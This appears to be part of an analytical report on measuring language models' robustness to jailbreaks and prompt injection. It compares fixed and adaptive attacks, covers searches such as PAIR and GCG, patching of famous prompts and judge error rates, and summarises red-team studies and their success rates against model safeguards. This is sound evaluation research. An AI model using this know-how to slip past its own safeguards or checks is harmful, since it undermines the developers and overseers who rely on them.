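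An average is easier to defend for comparing systems that all faced the same attacks, but averages from tests with different attack sets can't be compared. The first version of the MLCommons test reported a Resilience Gap of 19.8 points for text models, and v1.0 reports 7.57. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this as progress in safety, because the systems, seed prompts, attacks and judge had all changed. The choice of systems alone could account for much of the drop. In v1.0 the mean gap was about 21 points for the three smaller systems, which implies a mean of roughly zero for the five larger ones.

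### Systems that did better under attack

Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when asked directly, although jailbreaks are meant to increase unsafe responses. Maple and colleagues offer three possible explanations but say they cannot distinguish between them using their data.

An attack may fail because the system does not understand the disguised request. If the bookshop's assistant cannot decode an encoded question, it will not reveal the culprit, even if it was never trained to avoid spoilers. Such a system is safe only until a more capable version replaces it. Maple and colleagues cite earlier research finding that such attacks fail on models below some level of ability and succeed above it unless safety training has covered the disguise. This could also explain why encoding tricks had low success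 rates in their test.

Some attacks get the model to answer in code or an unusual format, so the judge may also have passed harmful answers as safe because it could not understand them. The measured rate would then still be a valid lower bound, but a looser one.

The remaining explanation is that the system recognised the jailbreak and refused because of its form, regardless of the request inside it. The bookshop could check this by asking a harmless question, such as who wrote the novel, inside the same role-play. If the assistant refuses even that, it is reacting to the role-play rather than the spoiler. Such a refusal protects against the tested disguise but perhaps not against others. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future.

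How Maple and colleagues screened the seed prompts could also have contributed. Each prompt had drawn unsafe responses from some models when asked directly, but the researchers did not screen the disguised versions in the same way. This may have raised the baseline a little relative to the attacks, though they also preferred requests that most models had handled safely, which would counteract this.

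Whatever causes a negative gap, the worst-case rate cannot be lower than the baseline rate, because asking directly is itself an attack that the threat model permits. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, a direct request is the transformation T that leaves the goal P unchanged. An evaluator should therefore report the higher of the baseline rate and the best attack's rate. For sexual content, the one hazard with a negative pooled gap, the baseline gives the better bound.

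### Why famous prompts lose force

Developers read the same papers and forums as attackers, so once a jailbreak prompt is well known, they can train the next model to refuse it or train a filter to recognise it. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to work less well for this reason, so in most cases they took only the mechanism from the public source and wrote a new version that could carry any request. They did not publish a comparison of copied and rewritten prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Xu and colleagues add that benchmarks can go out of date, because an attack that once worked may fail on a newer version of the same model.

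Patching can lower the measured rate under attack without lowering the worst-case rate. Suppose the bookshop blocks the exact wording of all three jailbreaks in the evaluator's test. The measured rate drops to zero, but if a customer can still learn who the culprit is by rephrasing one of them, the worst-case rate may not have changed. An evaluator who runs the same famous prompts every year should expect the results to improve, and cannot tell from that improvement alone whether the models have become safer.

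MLCommons keeps its attacks secret. Maple and colleagues argue that developers can train against a public set of prompts and so raise their models' scores without making the models more robust in general. Secrecy also prevents most readers from checking the attacks. MLCommons offers controlled access to auditors and trusted researchers, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack implementations. The seed prompts still come from a public practice set, but MLCommons plans to replace them with private ones.

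FAR.AI relies more on rewriting its attacks. Its toolkit can easily generate new combinations, so a developer who patches a few hundred of them has not patched the rest. But before publishing their report, Timm and colleagues sent the companies an unredacted version to help them improve their defences. If the companies act on it, the same 1,500 variants will be a weaker test next time, even if other combinations of the same blocks still work.

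### Whether an adapted attack is still canonical

A canonical attack is a method rather than a particular wording, so a rewritten version of a famous prompt can still be canonical. For example, a role-play jailbreak with a new character and plot still uses a published, widely studied method. But rewriting the prompt can change what the result means.

The success rate now depends partly on the skill of whoever rewrote the prompt. Two teams could start from the same published idea and get very different results, just as PAIR's success rate depended on which instruction template it used. If FAR.AI's version of an attack succeeded on 80% of goals and another team's on 30%, each figure would be the success rate of that team's implementation, not of the canonical attack, and other researchers could not reproduce either without the exact prompts.

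Rewriting also changes which attackers the bound applies to. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks that a person could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes. The finished attacks could not be found this way, and a novice who copies a prompt from a forum may get one that the developer has already patched. FAR.AI's result is therefore a lower bound for an attacker who can rewrite and combine public ideas, or who has obtained FAR.AI's variants, but not necessarily for one who can only copy and paste. The random pool does not solve this problem, because novices presumably do not combine augmentations at random either.

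An evaluator can also adapt an attack too much. If they revise a prompt based on how the model under test responds, it becomes an adaptive attack, wherever the prompt came from. Both teams took some care to avoid this. Timm and colleagues did not optimise the expert pool for any particular model or domain, and Maple and colleagues tuned their attacks on development models that they meant to keep out of the test.

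An attack can reasonably be called canonical if someone who had read only the public description, and had seen no answers from the model under test, could have written the evaluator's version. A new persona prompt or a standard encoding would usually qualify. The small number of the 67 building blocks that FAR.AI developed in house would not. The expert red-teamer's combinations are harder to classify, because most of their parts are public but the red-teamer's knowledge of which parts to combine is not. That knowledge made a variant 12 to 26 times as likely to be a universal jailbreak.

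## Fixed or adaptive attacks: the case for each

The attacks in the MLCommons and FAR.AI tests stay the same when a model refuses, although a real attacker could change them. Evaluators who leave out adaptive attacks argue that fixed ones are cheaper, easier to repeat and compare, closer to what unskilled attackers do, and less dangerous to create. They also point out that one success is enough to disprove a claim of robustness. These are mostly good arguments, but they don't justify all the conclusions people tend to draw from a fixed test.

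### Cost

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search against the live target because a search makes many attempts per goal. They judged such a search practical for a handful of prompts but not for all their variants and attacker goals. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that GCG, at the settings in its original paper, makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps to produce one short string. Running it separately for each of FAR.AI's 360 goals would take about 92 million queries per model.

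This argument doesn't apply to attackers, who need to run fewer searches than evaluators. The bookshop customer wants the ending of one novel from one assistant, so a search is practical. The resources needed for a full evaluation explain why evaluators leave searches out, but give no reason to think attackers will do the same.

Some searches also take little compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) ran PAIR on 200 harmful requests with up to ten attempts each. This took half an hour to an hour on a single graphics processor, the same as a set of fixed templates. GCG took three to ten hours, even though the paper limited it to ten steps. An evaluator with enough compute to run fixed prompts on one small model can therefore usually run PAIR as well.

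The cost argument is much stronger for attacks designed for a particular defence, because somebody skilled has to study the defence first. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. It used 420 test cases for fixed attacks but only 40 for adaptive ones, because running every adaptive attack on every case cost too much.

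### Repeating and comparing results

A second team can check a fixed-attack result by sending the same prompts to the same model, but an adaptive result depends partly on who adapted the attacks. For example, two teams attacked the same three defences against prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports adaptive success rates of up to 50%, while *The Attacker Moves Second* reports 71% to 96%. The teams used different models and test cases, which probably explains some of the difference, but a reader can't tell how much.

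Fixed tests are often hard to repeat too. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, FAR.AI redacts details of the ones that worked, and companies update their hosted models. Automated searches, however, can be fairly repeatable. Ehghaghi and colleagues published their code and ran each search with ten random seeds, and their 95% margins of error on the success rates were at most about 3 percentage points. Poor repeatability is therefore a reason to be careful with results from human experts, but only a weak reason to avoid published search algorithms.

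Fixed attacks have a clearer advantage for comparing models. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 and its successor Grok 4.5 on the same 1,500 variants. The number of expert-built variants that were universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed similar or rose. If the team had adapted its attacks to each version separately, the drop in biology might only have meant that the red-teamer was less effective against Grok 4.5.

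But the same prompt can be a harder test for one model than for another. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If that set includes jailbreaks that OpenAI found by attacking Sol, the comparison favours Astra, and more so if OpenAI then trained Astra to resist them. The figures would still show that Astra resists these jailbreaks better, but not how the two models compare against an attacker who develops new jailbreaks for each.

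### Unskilled attackers

Most people who try to misuse a model are presumably not security researchers. If they copy whatever they find online, a fixed set of public jailbreaks imitates them more closely than a month of expert work does. Two sources give some support for treating this group separately. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop a similar jailbreak. *The Attacker Moves Second* strongly criticises fixed tests but concedes that filters have practical value because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

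However, an unskilled person can use a language model to write the attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the safety training from 22 open models and had them attack 29 target models, in more than 600 pairings. The attacking models used four published methods that imitate human persuasion, including PAIR, on 50 harmful requests with up to 25 attempts each. An attacking model's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Someone who runs the same attack software with a better open model therefore gets a better attack without needing more skill.

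Unskilled people can also paste in a universal jailbreak that an expert has posted, until the developer blocks it. A fixed set of attacks compiled before it was posted won't contain it.

It seems best to keep the argument for fixed attacks but apply it to a smaller group of attackers. A fixed set of current public prompts is a reasonable model of someone who copies and pastes. For someone who can install a program, the evaluator should add an off-the-shelf automated search, which PAIR shows can take few queries.

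### The danger of creating new attacks

An evaluator who succeeds with an adaptive attack has created a new jailbreak, perhaps a prompt that gets a widely used model to help with biological weapons. The evaluator must then store it safely, decide whom to tell and accept the risk of a leak. Testing with a public jailbreak adds much less danger, because attackers already have it.

This is a strong argument against careless publication but a weaker one against testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that withholding such results would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would keep relying on defences that only appear robust. An evaluator can also test without publishing. FAR.AI, for example, redacted its public report and offers the full version to governments, developers and established researchers on request.

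Fixed tests can have this problem too. FAR.AI's expert combinations never adapted to a model's answers, but hundreds of them were working universal jailbreaks that had not been public in that form.

The danger also depends on whether anybody can repair the model. A company can patch a hosted model after a private warning but, as the AI Security Institute notes, it cannot patch the copies of an open-weight model that users already have. The institute also notes, however, that basic techniques cheaply remove such models' refusals altogether, so a new jailbreak gives people who misuse them little they didn't already have.

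### One success disproves a claim of robustness

If the bookshop advertises that no customer can get its assistant to reveal a culprit, one customer with one old role-play prompt can refute the claim, and a better attack would add nothing. The same is true of a developer's claim that nobody can extract weapons instructions from its model. FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards relies on this reasoning. Timm and colleagues write that a model that fails the standard is guaranteed to lack state-of-the-art security, but a model that meets it isn't guaranteed to be secure.

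However, the argument works only if an attack succeeds, since a failed attack doesn't refute anything. It also applies only to claims that a single case can refute. If the shop claims that fewer than 5% of spoiler requests succeed, one spoiled novel doesn't disprove the claim, so the evaluator needs to estimate the success rate with a margin of error.

An evaluator can still use the asymmetry to save money by running fixed attacks first and moving on to adaptive ones only if those fail. Adaptive attacks are most informative on models that resist the fixed ones, and there is little point in spending a week designing an attack on a model that a prompt from a forum can already jailbreak.

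### The case for adapting

The main argument for adaptive attacks is that determined attackers can read a refusal, guess what caused it and try something else. According to *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026), standard jailbreak benchmarks use static prompt sets and so implicitly assume an adversary who doesn't do this. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) starts from the premise that single-prompt jailbreaks increasingly fail as models improve, while attackers who work from the model's refusals remain a credible threat. If so, fixed prompt sets become less informative each year, even when the evaluator runs them correctly.

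*The Attacker Moves Second* takes its standard from computer security, where a defence counts as robust only if the strongest attacker can't reliably get past it. That attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. The paper evaluates only whether anyone can break each defence, and deliberately ignores how hard that is.

This standard can be too strict for practical decisions. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than it is worth, and that making attacks expensive may protect a system as effectively as blocking them. This argument supports limiting the adaptive attacker's budget, which the threat model already allows for, but it doesn't justify assuming that the attacker never adapts.

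Developers can fit a whole defence to known attacks, as well as patch famous prompts. Some train a defence on examples of published attacks and then test it on similar ones. In most machine learning, a system that has overfitted (learned its training examples too closely) is still somewhat useful on new cases. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that security is different because attackers seek out the cases a defence didn't anticipate. It adds that defences with near-zero reported attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. This doesn't make a low success rate a bad sign in general.

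Readers may also mistake a low score for an estimate of vulnerability when it is only a lower bound. An evaluator may write "at least 0%" and mean it, but a manager choosing between two filters will usually take the one with the lower number. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* warns that a defence chosen for its score on a static benchmark can fail once an attacker optimises against it. Such a failure does not make the lower bound invalid.

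### Rates before and after adaptation

The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Under adaptive attack, most of the twelve had rates above 90%, and the most resistant filter had a rate of 71%.

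The researchers could compare fixed and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark for some defences. Two defences that add instructions to the prompt had attack success rates as low as 1% under the benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% under adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist known attacks, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96% under adaptive attacks.

Most of the twelve defences are meant to stop prompt injection, so the figures need some care when applied to jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one of the two defences aimed mainly at jailbreaks and 100% against the other, so there is no sign that jailbreak defences did better. The researchers also chose which defences to test, used different procedures for them and warned against comparing their numbers. The results show that a defence can have a near-zero attack success rate under fixed attacks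 and still fail almost completely under adaptive ones, and that this happened repeatedly. They don't show what share of commercial systems would fail in the same way.

Adaptive tests also miss some successful attacks. On a selected subset of the cases, the paper's automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while its human participants collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part in that competition, so their combined result doesn't represent a typical attacker. But an evaluator who had run only the automated search would have reported 69% as the adaptive rate, which would have been another loose lower bound.

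*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. It took the most successful attack of each kind against each defence, then averaged the success rates over defences. With adaptive attacks, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on the small open model Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the increase could come from easier cases, because the adaptive rate covers 40 cases from a subset chosen as vulnerable, while the fixed rate covers all 420. But *The Attacker Moves Second* reports higher figures for three of the same defences, which suggests that a better adaptive attacker might have succeeded much more often.

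### Expert hours

The AI Security Institute reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, so it doesn't need to choose a list of attacks. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 describes a fortyfold difference between two models tested for biological misuse. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first model, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

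A fixed set that happened to include the right public attack would therefore have come close to the worst-case rate for the first model. It would probably have fallen well short for the second, since an expert is unlikely to spend seven hours inventing a jailbreak if a known one works. The two models had similar worst-case rates for an expert with a full day but very different ones for an expert with half an hour, so stating how much time the attacker has matters as much here as stating the success rate.

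The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. Its researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

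Timm and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, in the week of 29 June 2026. None of their 1,500 fixed variants was a universal jailbreak in cyber or any other domain, whereas the institute had complete success after six hours of expert work. The two results aren't a clean comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks, because FAR.AI may have tested the updated safeguards, and it used different requests and a different rule for success. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, but FAR.AI's result can't show whether it had, because the same attacks might also have failed on the version that the institute broke.

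If an expert needs six or seven hours for each model in each domain, covering four models in five domains would take up to 140 hours, or about four working weeks. A publicly funded institute can afford that. Deciding when to stop is harder, because an expert who has found nothing after seven hours doesn't know whether an eighth would be enough. The six- and seven-hour figures also come from successful attempts by some of the world's most practised testers, so they are poor estimates of how long other attackers would need.

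### How success grows with computing power

In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues studied the attacker's budget more systematically. They used three published methods to attack ten open models of up to 8 billion parameters each. The first method picks at random from eight fixed templates on each attempt. The other two, PAIR and GCG, are searches. The requests came from two public lists, one of 200 and one of 100, and the attacker had up to ten queries per request.

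They measured the computation each attack used in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Running a model with N parameters on a text of L tokens (words or parts of words) takes roughly 2NL operations. For each query budget λ, they calculated the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within λ queries and the average computation used per request, counting only up to the first success. Plotting the share against the average gives a curve of risk against compute.

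The table gives the attack's success rate against six of the models, within ten queries, on the list of 200 requests. The number in brackets is the average computation, in trillions of operations, at which the attack first succeeded on half the requests.

| Model | Fixed templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% (8) | 99% (16) | 99% (20) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 94% (23) | 97% (39) | 73% (400) |
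| Qwen3-4B | 86% (21) | 98% (31) | 36% (never) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 83% (25) | 75% (45) | 67% (189) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after first tuning stage | 50% (52) | 42% (never) | 31% (never) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after last tuning stage | 90% (26) | 79% (72) | 54% (504) |

A single success rate hides much of the difference in how much computation it takes to break each model. The templates succeed on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter version, but breaking the larger model half the time takes nearly three times as much computation. With GCG, which needs more computation than the templates, the larger model takes twenty times as much as the smaller one.

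On most of these models, the fixed templates succeeded more often than the GCG search, and sometimes more often than PAIR. GCG ran for only ten steps instead of its usual 500, so it wasn't tested at full strength. Still, the results show that an adaptive attack isn't automatically stronger than a fixed one, so an evaluator should keep the fixed attacks after adding a search.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. It looks safer than the original against PAIR, with a rate of 75% instead of 98%, but more dangerous against GCG, with 67% instead of 36%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that its developers trained it on attacks in natural language, whereas GCG produces strings unlike anything a person would write. Even with PAIR alone, which model looks safer can depend on the budget. The original resists better at low budgets, and the safety-trained version does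 at higher ones.

On this safety-trained model, the computation needed for attacks to succeed on half the requests also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment and cybercrime at opposite ends of the range. An amount of computation that seems ample for testing one field may therefore be too little for another.

More computing power doesn't always make an attack more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues also ran GCG on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried the resulting prompts on a different model, Qwen3-8B. The success rate on Qwen3-8B rose quickly, then levelled off at 15% however much more computation they used on the small model. Timm and colleagues likewise say that static attacks tend to plateau on the most robust targets.

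None of the three attacks is tailored to a particular model's defences, a limitation that the paper acknowledges. Its curves therefore show how the success of published attacks depends on effort, but not how much more successful a specially designed attack would be. The models tested are also much smaller than those that companies sell.

### Why no multiplier works

An evaluator can't reliably estimate the worst-case rate by running only fixed attacks and multiplying their success rate by a constant, such as three. For several of the defences above, the fixed-attack rate is zero, so any multiplier would wrongly predict a worst-case rate of zero. At the other end of the scale, a model with a fixed-attack rate of 80% can't have a worst-case rate above 100%, so the multiplier can't be more than 1.25.

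The figures already given also rule out adding a fixed number of percentage points or multiplying the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), even though multiplying the odds never gives a rate above 100%.

| Comparison | Fixed | Adaptive | Points added | Rate multiplied by | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* | 1% | 95% | 94 | 95 | about 1,900 |
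| Trained defence in *The Attacker Moves Second* | 2% | 96% | 94 | 48 | about 1,200 |
| Average over defences on Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% | 20 | 1.9 | about 2.6 |

The figures in the first row are approximate because they use the lowest fixed rate for the two prompting defences and treat "above 95%" as 95%. More precise figures would almost certainly still leave a large gap between 1,900 and 2.6.

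Panfilov and colleagues help explain why the multiplier varies. They found that attack success against a given target follows an S-shaped curve in the capability gap between attacker and target. In their model, each step up in the attacker's capability multiplies the odds of success by a constant. If one improvement multiplies the odds by ten, an attack success rate of 1% rises to 9%, 20% rises to 71%, and 50% rises to 91%. The rates themselves are multiplied by about 9, 3.6 and 1.8. They also fitted a separate curve for each target, so the effect of a better attacker on one model isn't enough to predict its effect on another.

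An evaluator could use their curves to choose a correction suited to each model if capability predicts attack success, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak, apart from four early Llama models that were much more robust than their capability would predict. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their robustness in a public attack competition and found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. It concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into defences. The results may differ because the first study used language models as attackers and the second used people. Either way, capability is a poor basis for correcting the score of a model with unusual safeguards.

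*CART* (2026) compared replayed test prompts with a search that started from the same prompts. It likewise found that the search exposed weaknesses particular to each model rather than raising failure rates uniformly, as one would expect if models fail for different reasons. For example, two bookshop assistants could both have a failure rate of zero on the same fixed test, even if one only blocks a list of banned phrases and the other checks every reply against the plot of the novel. A customer who rephrases the question would get every ending from the first assistant and none from the second.

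The gap between the success rate of fixed attacks and the worst-case rate tends to matter most when the fixed attacks fail. If they already succeed on 90% of goals, better attacks can add at most 10 points, and nobody would call the model safe even without them. If they succeed on none, the worst-case rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and this is when a developer is most tempted to release the model. A zero from a varied and recent set of attacks is still some evidence that the model is harder to break, because models with serious defences resist such sets better. It is better evidence of how much effort an attacker needs than of the success rate the attacker will eventually reach.

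An evaluator who has run both kinds of test on several similar systems could use the differences between the results to make a forecast for the next one. That forecast would have a wide margin of error and would no longer be a lower bound.

### Which claims need adaptive tests

| Claim | Is a fixed test enough? |
|---|---|
| The model is vulnerable | Yes, if an attack within the threat model succeeds |
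| The new version resists jailbreaks that broke the old one | Yes |
| People who copy current public jailbreaks rarely succeed | Yes, if the set resembles what they copy |
| One model is more robust than another | Only against the tested attacks |
| A defence works | No |
| A model is safe to release | No |

The second claim is about known attacks, so they are the right test for it. Software developers call this regression testing, which means checking whether an old fault has come back. OpenAI did this on GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing, then ran new rounds of automated attacks to check the improvement. A developer who wants to make both claims needs both kinds of test, because each supports a different claim.

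The claim that a defence works covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, including those by people who know about the defence. The evaluator therefore has to give somebody the design, a budget and a real incentive to break it. If they fail, the evaluator can conclude only that the defence survived that much effort. As *The Attacker Moves Second* puts it, the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

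To claim that a model is safe to release, a developer needs the same kind of test on the whole system, including its filters and account checks, for every field in which misuse would be serious. The developer also needs evidence about harm, which jailbreak tests don't provide. If skilled people have tried to break the safeguards, the developer could reasonably argue that breaking them takes more skill and time than the likely attackers have, without having to show that the worst-case rate is zero.

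Outsiders can do this before release only if the developer gives them access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the AI Security Institute's testers had worked with early safeguards and classifier data in previous evaluations, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. The institute didn't get that access for the company's September 2026 model. It can still test the public version, but attackers will already be able to exploit any weakness it finds.

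## When the measured rate is not a lower bound

A fixed set of attacks usually makes a model look safer than it is, which is consistent with a lower bound, but errors in the other direction can invalidate the bound. The bound holds for an attack's true success rate, and an evaluator only has a measured rate. The measured rate can be higher than the worst case if the judge counts failures as successes, if some of the attacker goals are harmless, or if the test allows more attempts than the attacker would have.

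A larger sample doesn't solve any of these problems. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish sampling variation, which confidence intervals and significance tests deal with, from systematic mismeasurement, which they don't. If the judge is bad, testing ten times as many goals only narrows the confidence interval around a wrong estimate.

### How judge errors change the rate

Suppose the bookshop's evaluator tries one jailbreak once on each of many novels, and the assistant really reveals the culprit for a share α of them. The share of these real successes that the judge catches is its true positive rate, or TPR. The judge also wrongly counts some failures as successes, and the share of failures it gets wrong in this way is its false positive rate, or FPR. Real successes add TPR·α to the measured rate and failures add FPR·(1 − α), which gives the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use:

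expected measured rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

On average, the measured rate is below α only if the judge misses more successes than it invents, which means that FPR·(1 − α) < (1 − TPR)·α. Rearranging gives:

α/(1 − α) > FPR/(1 − TPR)

The left side is the odds of success, and the right side is the ratio of the judge's two error rates. For a judge that makes both kinds of error, the measured rate is therefore conservative when the true rate is above a threshold and too high when it is below it.

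The bookshop's judge might be a program that catches 80% of real spoilers but also counts 10% of innocent replies as spoilers, perhaps because it reacts to any character's name. An assistant that never revealed anything would then score 10%. The threshold odds are 0.10/0.20, or one to two, so this judge overstates every true rate below a third. If the evaluator measures 12%, solving the formula for α gives (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or about 3%. In a test of 1,000 novels, the assistant would have spoiled about 29. The judge would have caught 23 of those and wrongly counted another 97 replies as spoilers.

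This error affects low rates most, and therefore models with good safeguards, because there are few successes to miss and many failures to misread as successes.

An evaluator who only wants a lower bound doesn't need to know how many successes the judge misses. TPR can't be more than 1, so α must be at least (m − FPR)/(1 − FPR), where m is the expected measured rate. The bookshop's best jailbreak extracted 20 culprits from 100 novels. If the FPR is 10%, the measured 20% gives a lower bound of about 11%. To allow for sampling error, the evaluator can start from the lower limit of 14%, which reduces the bound to about 4%. This still treats the 10% FPR as exact, though the evaluator has probably estimated it from a small sample.

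### FAR.AI's check of its judge

In FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each reply for compliance, relevance to the attacker's goal, and how much of a checklist of harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a success only if all three scores were high enough. Such a judge would probably produce few false positives and many misses.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 replies by hand, and Timm and colleagues compared their labels with the judge's verdicts. The judge had counted 8 of 354 failures (2.3%) as successes and missed 58 of 246 successes (23.6%). With these error rates, the measured rate is below the true rate only if the true rate is above about 9%. The last column of this table gives this threshold for each domain.

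| Domain | Failures counted as successes | Successes missed | Measured rate is conservative above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 0% |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 28% |
| Cyber | 0 of 92 | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 0% |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 14 of 52 (26.9%) | 4% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 (2.2%) | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 9% |
| All | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) | 9% |

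So a measured 15% would be a reasonable lower bound for explosives but not for chemical weapons. The false positive rates of zero are very uncertain. Biology had only 20 failures to check, so the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs up to 16%. At that rate, the threshold would be about 33%.

The pooled 9% also depends on how the team chose the 600 replies. The team took 400 of them from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, balanced between replies the judge had counted as successes and replies it had rejected. If the judge normally counts far fewer than half of all replies as successes, this sample contains too many of them. That makes the false positive rate look too high and the miss rate too low, so the real threshold for these two models is probably below 9%.

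The other 200 were a random sample of replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely complied. None was a real success according to the final labels, but the judge counted two of GPT-5.5's 100 replies as successes. The measured rate for GPT-5.5 in that sample was therefore 2%, while the true rate was zero. Two replies are too few to estimate an error rate from, but they show that when a model is robust, every success in the results may be a mistake by the judge.

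The human labels also contained errors. The labellers first marked five of GPT-5.5's replies as successes that the judge had rejected. Reviewers who didn't know the earlier verdicts reclassified all five as failures. They re-examined only the 84 replies on which judge and labeller had disagreed, so any reply that both had got wrong stayed wrong. The corrections matter little here, because the first-pass error rates (2.9% and 28.5%) also give a threshold of about 9%.

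Despite these problems, FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low. An attack needs a measured rate of 75% to qualify, and at that level missed successes far outnumber false ones. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, an attack that worked on every goal would score about 76% on average, and would reach the required 54 of 72 goals only about two times in three. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, such an attack would average 48 of 72 and qualify less than one time in ten. These calculations assume that the misses are independent and that the error rates carry over to the models in the main results, of which only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the validation sample. Still, they suggest that the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that none exist. The drop from Grok 4.3's ten remains informative, because FAR.AI used the same kind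 of judge to count those ten.

### Accuracy is not enough

Evaluators often defend a judge by reporting its accuracy, the share of replies on which it agrees with human labels. Accuracy doesn't show whether the judge's errors raise or lower the measured rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. For the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the expected measured rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, so the expected measured rate is 60%.

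In a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Which model looks safer therefore depends on the judge. Unless the judges used different definitions of success, at least one was badly wrong about Haiku's rate.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges often used in jailbreak research on two sets of human-labelled replies. Five of the six rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that differences in their results would come from their procedures. JADES, which breaks each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, did best on both sets. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, came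 second. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse.

One of the sets, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. Human labellers counted 73 as successes, a true rate of 22%. The published percentages are enough to calculate each judge's error rates, and the formula then gives the rate each judge would measure if the true rate were 1%.

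| Judge | Accuracy | Failures counted as successes | Successes missed | Measured rate (true rate 22%) | Expected measured rate if the true rate were 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 3.9% | 8% | 23% | 5% |
| StrongReject | 93.0% | 5.8% | 11% | 24% | 7% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 11.7% | 25% | 26% | 12% |

All three overstate the rate, including the one that is 95% accurate. JADES makes a third as many errors of each kind as JailbreakBench's judge, but the ratio between the two kinds is the same, so both judges have the same threshold of about 32%. A better judge reduces the error without necessarily changing its direction. On the other set, JailbreakQR, JADES measured a rate of about 50% when the true rate was about 53%, so it understated the rate there after overstating it on the first set, much as the formula predicts.

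The last column probably overstates the problem for a model that refuses nearly everything, because flat refusals are easy to recognise and JailMeter-Eva contains none. FAR.AI's results on direct requests support this, since none of Claude Fable 5's 3,600 replies counted as a success. If the team used the same judge there, a false positive rate of 2.3% would have produced about 80 false successes. The false positive rate therefore depends on the kind of replies being judged, and an evaluator should estimate it on replies to the actual attacks.

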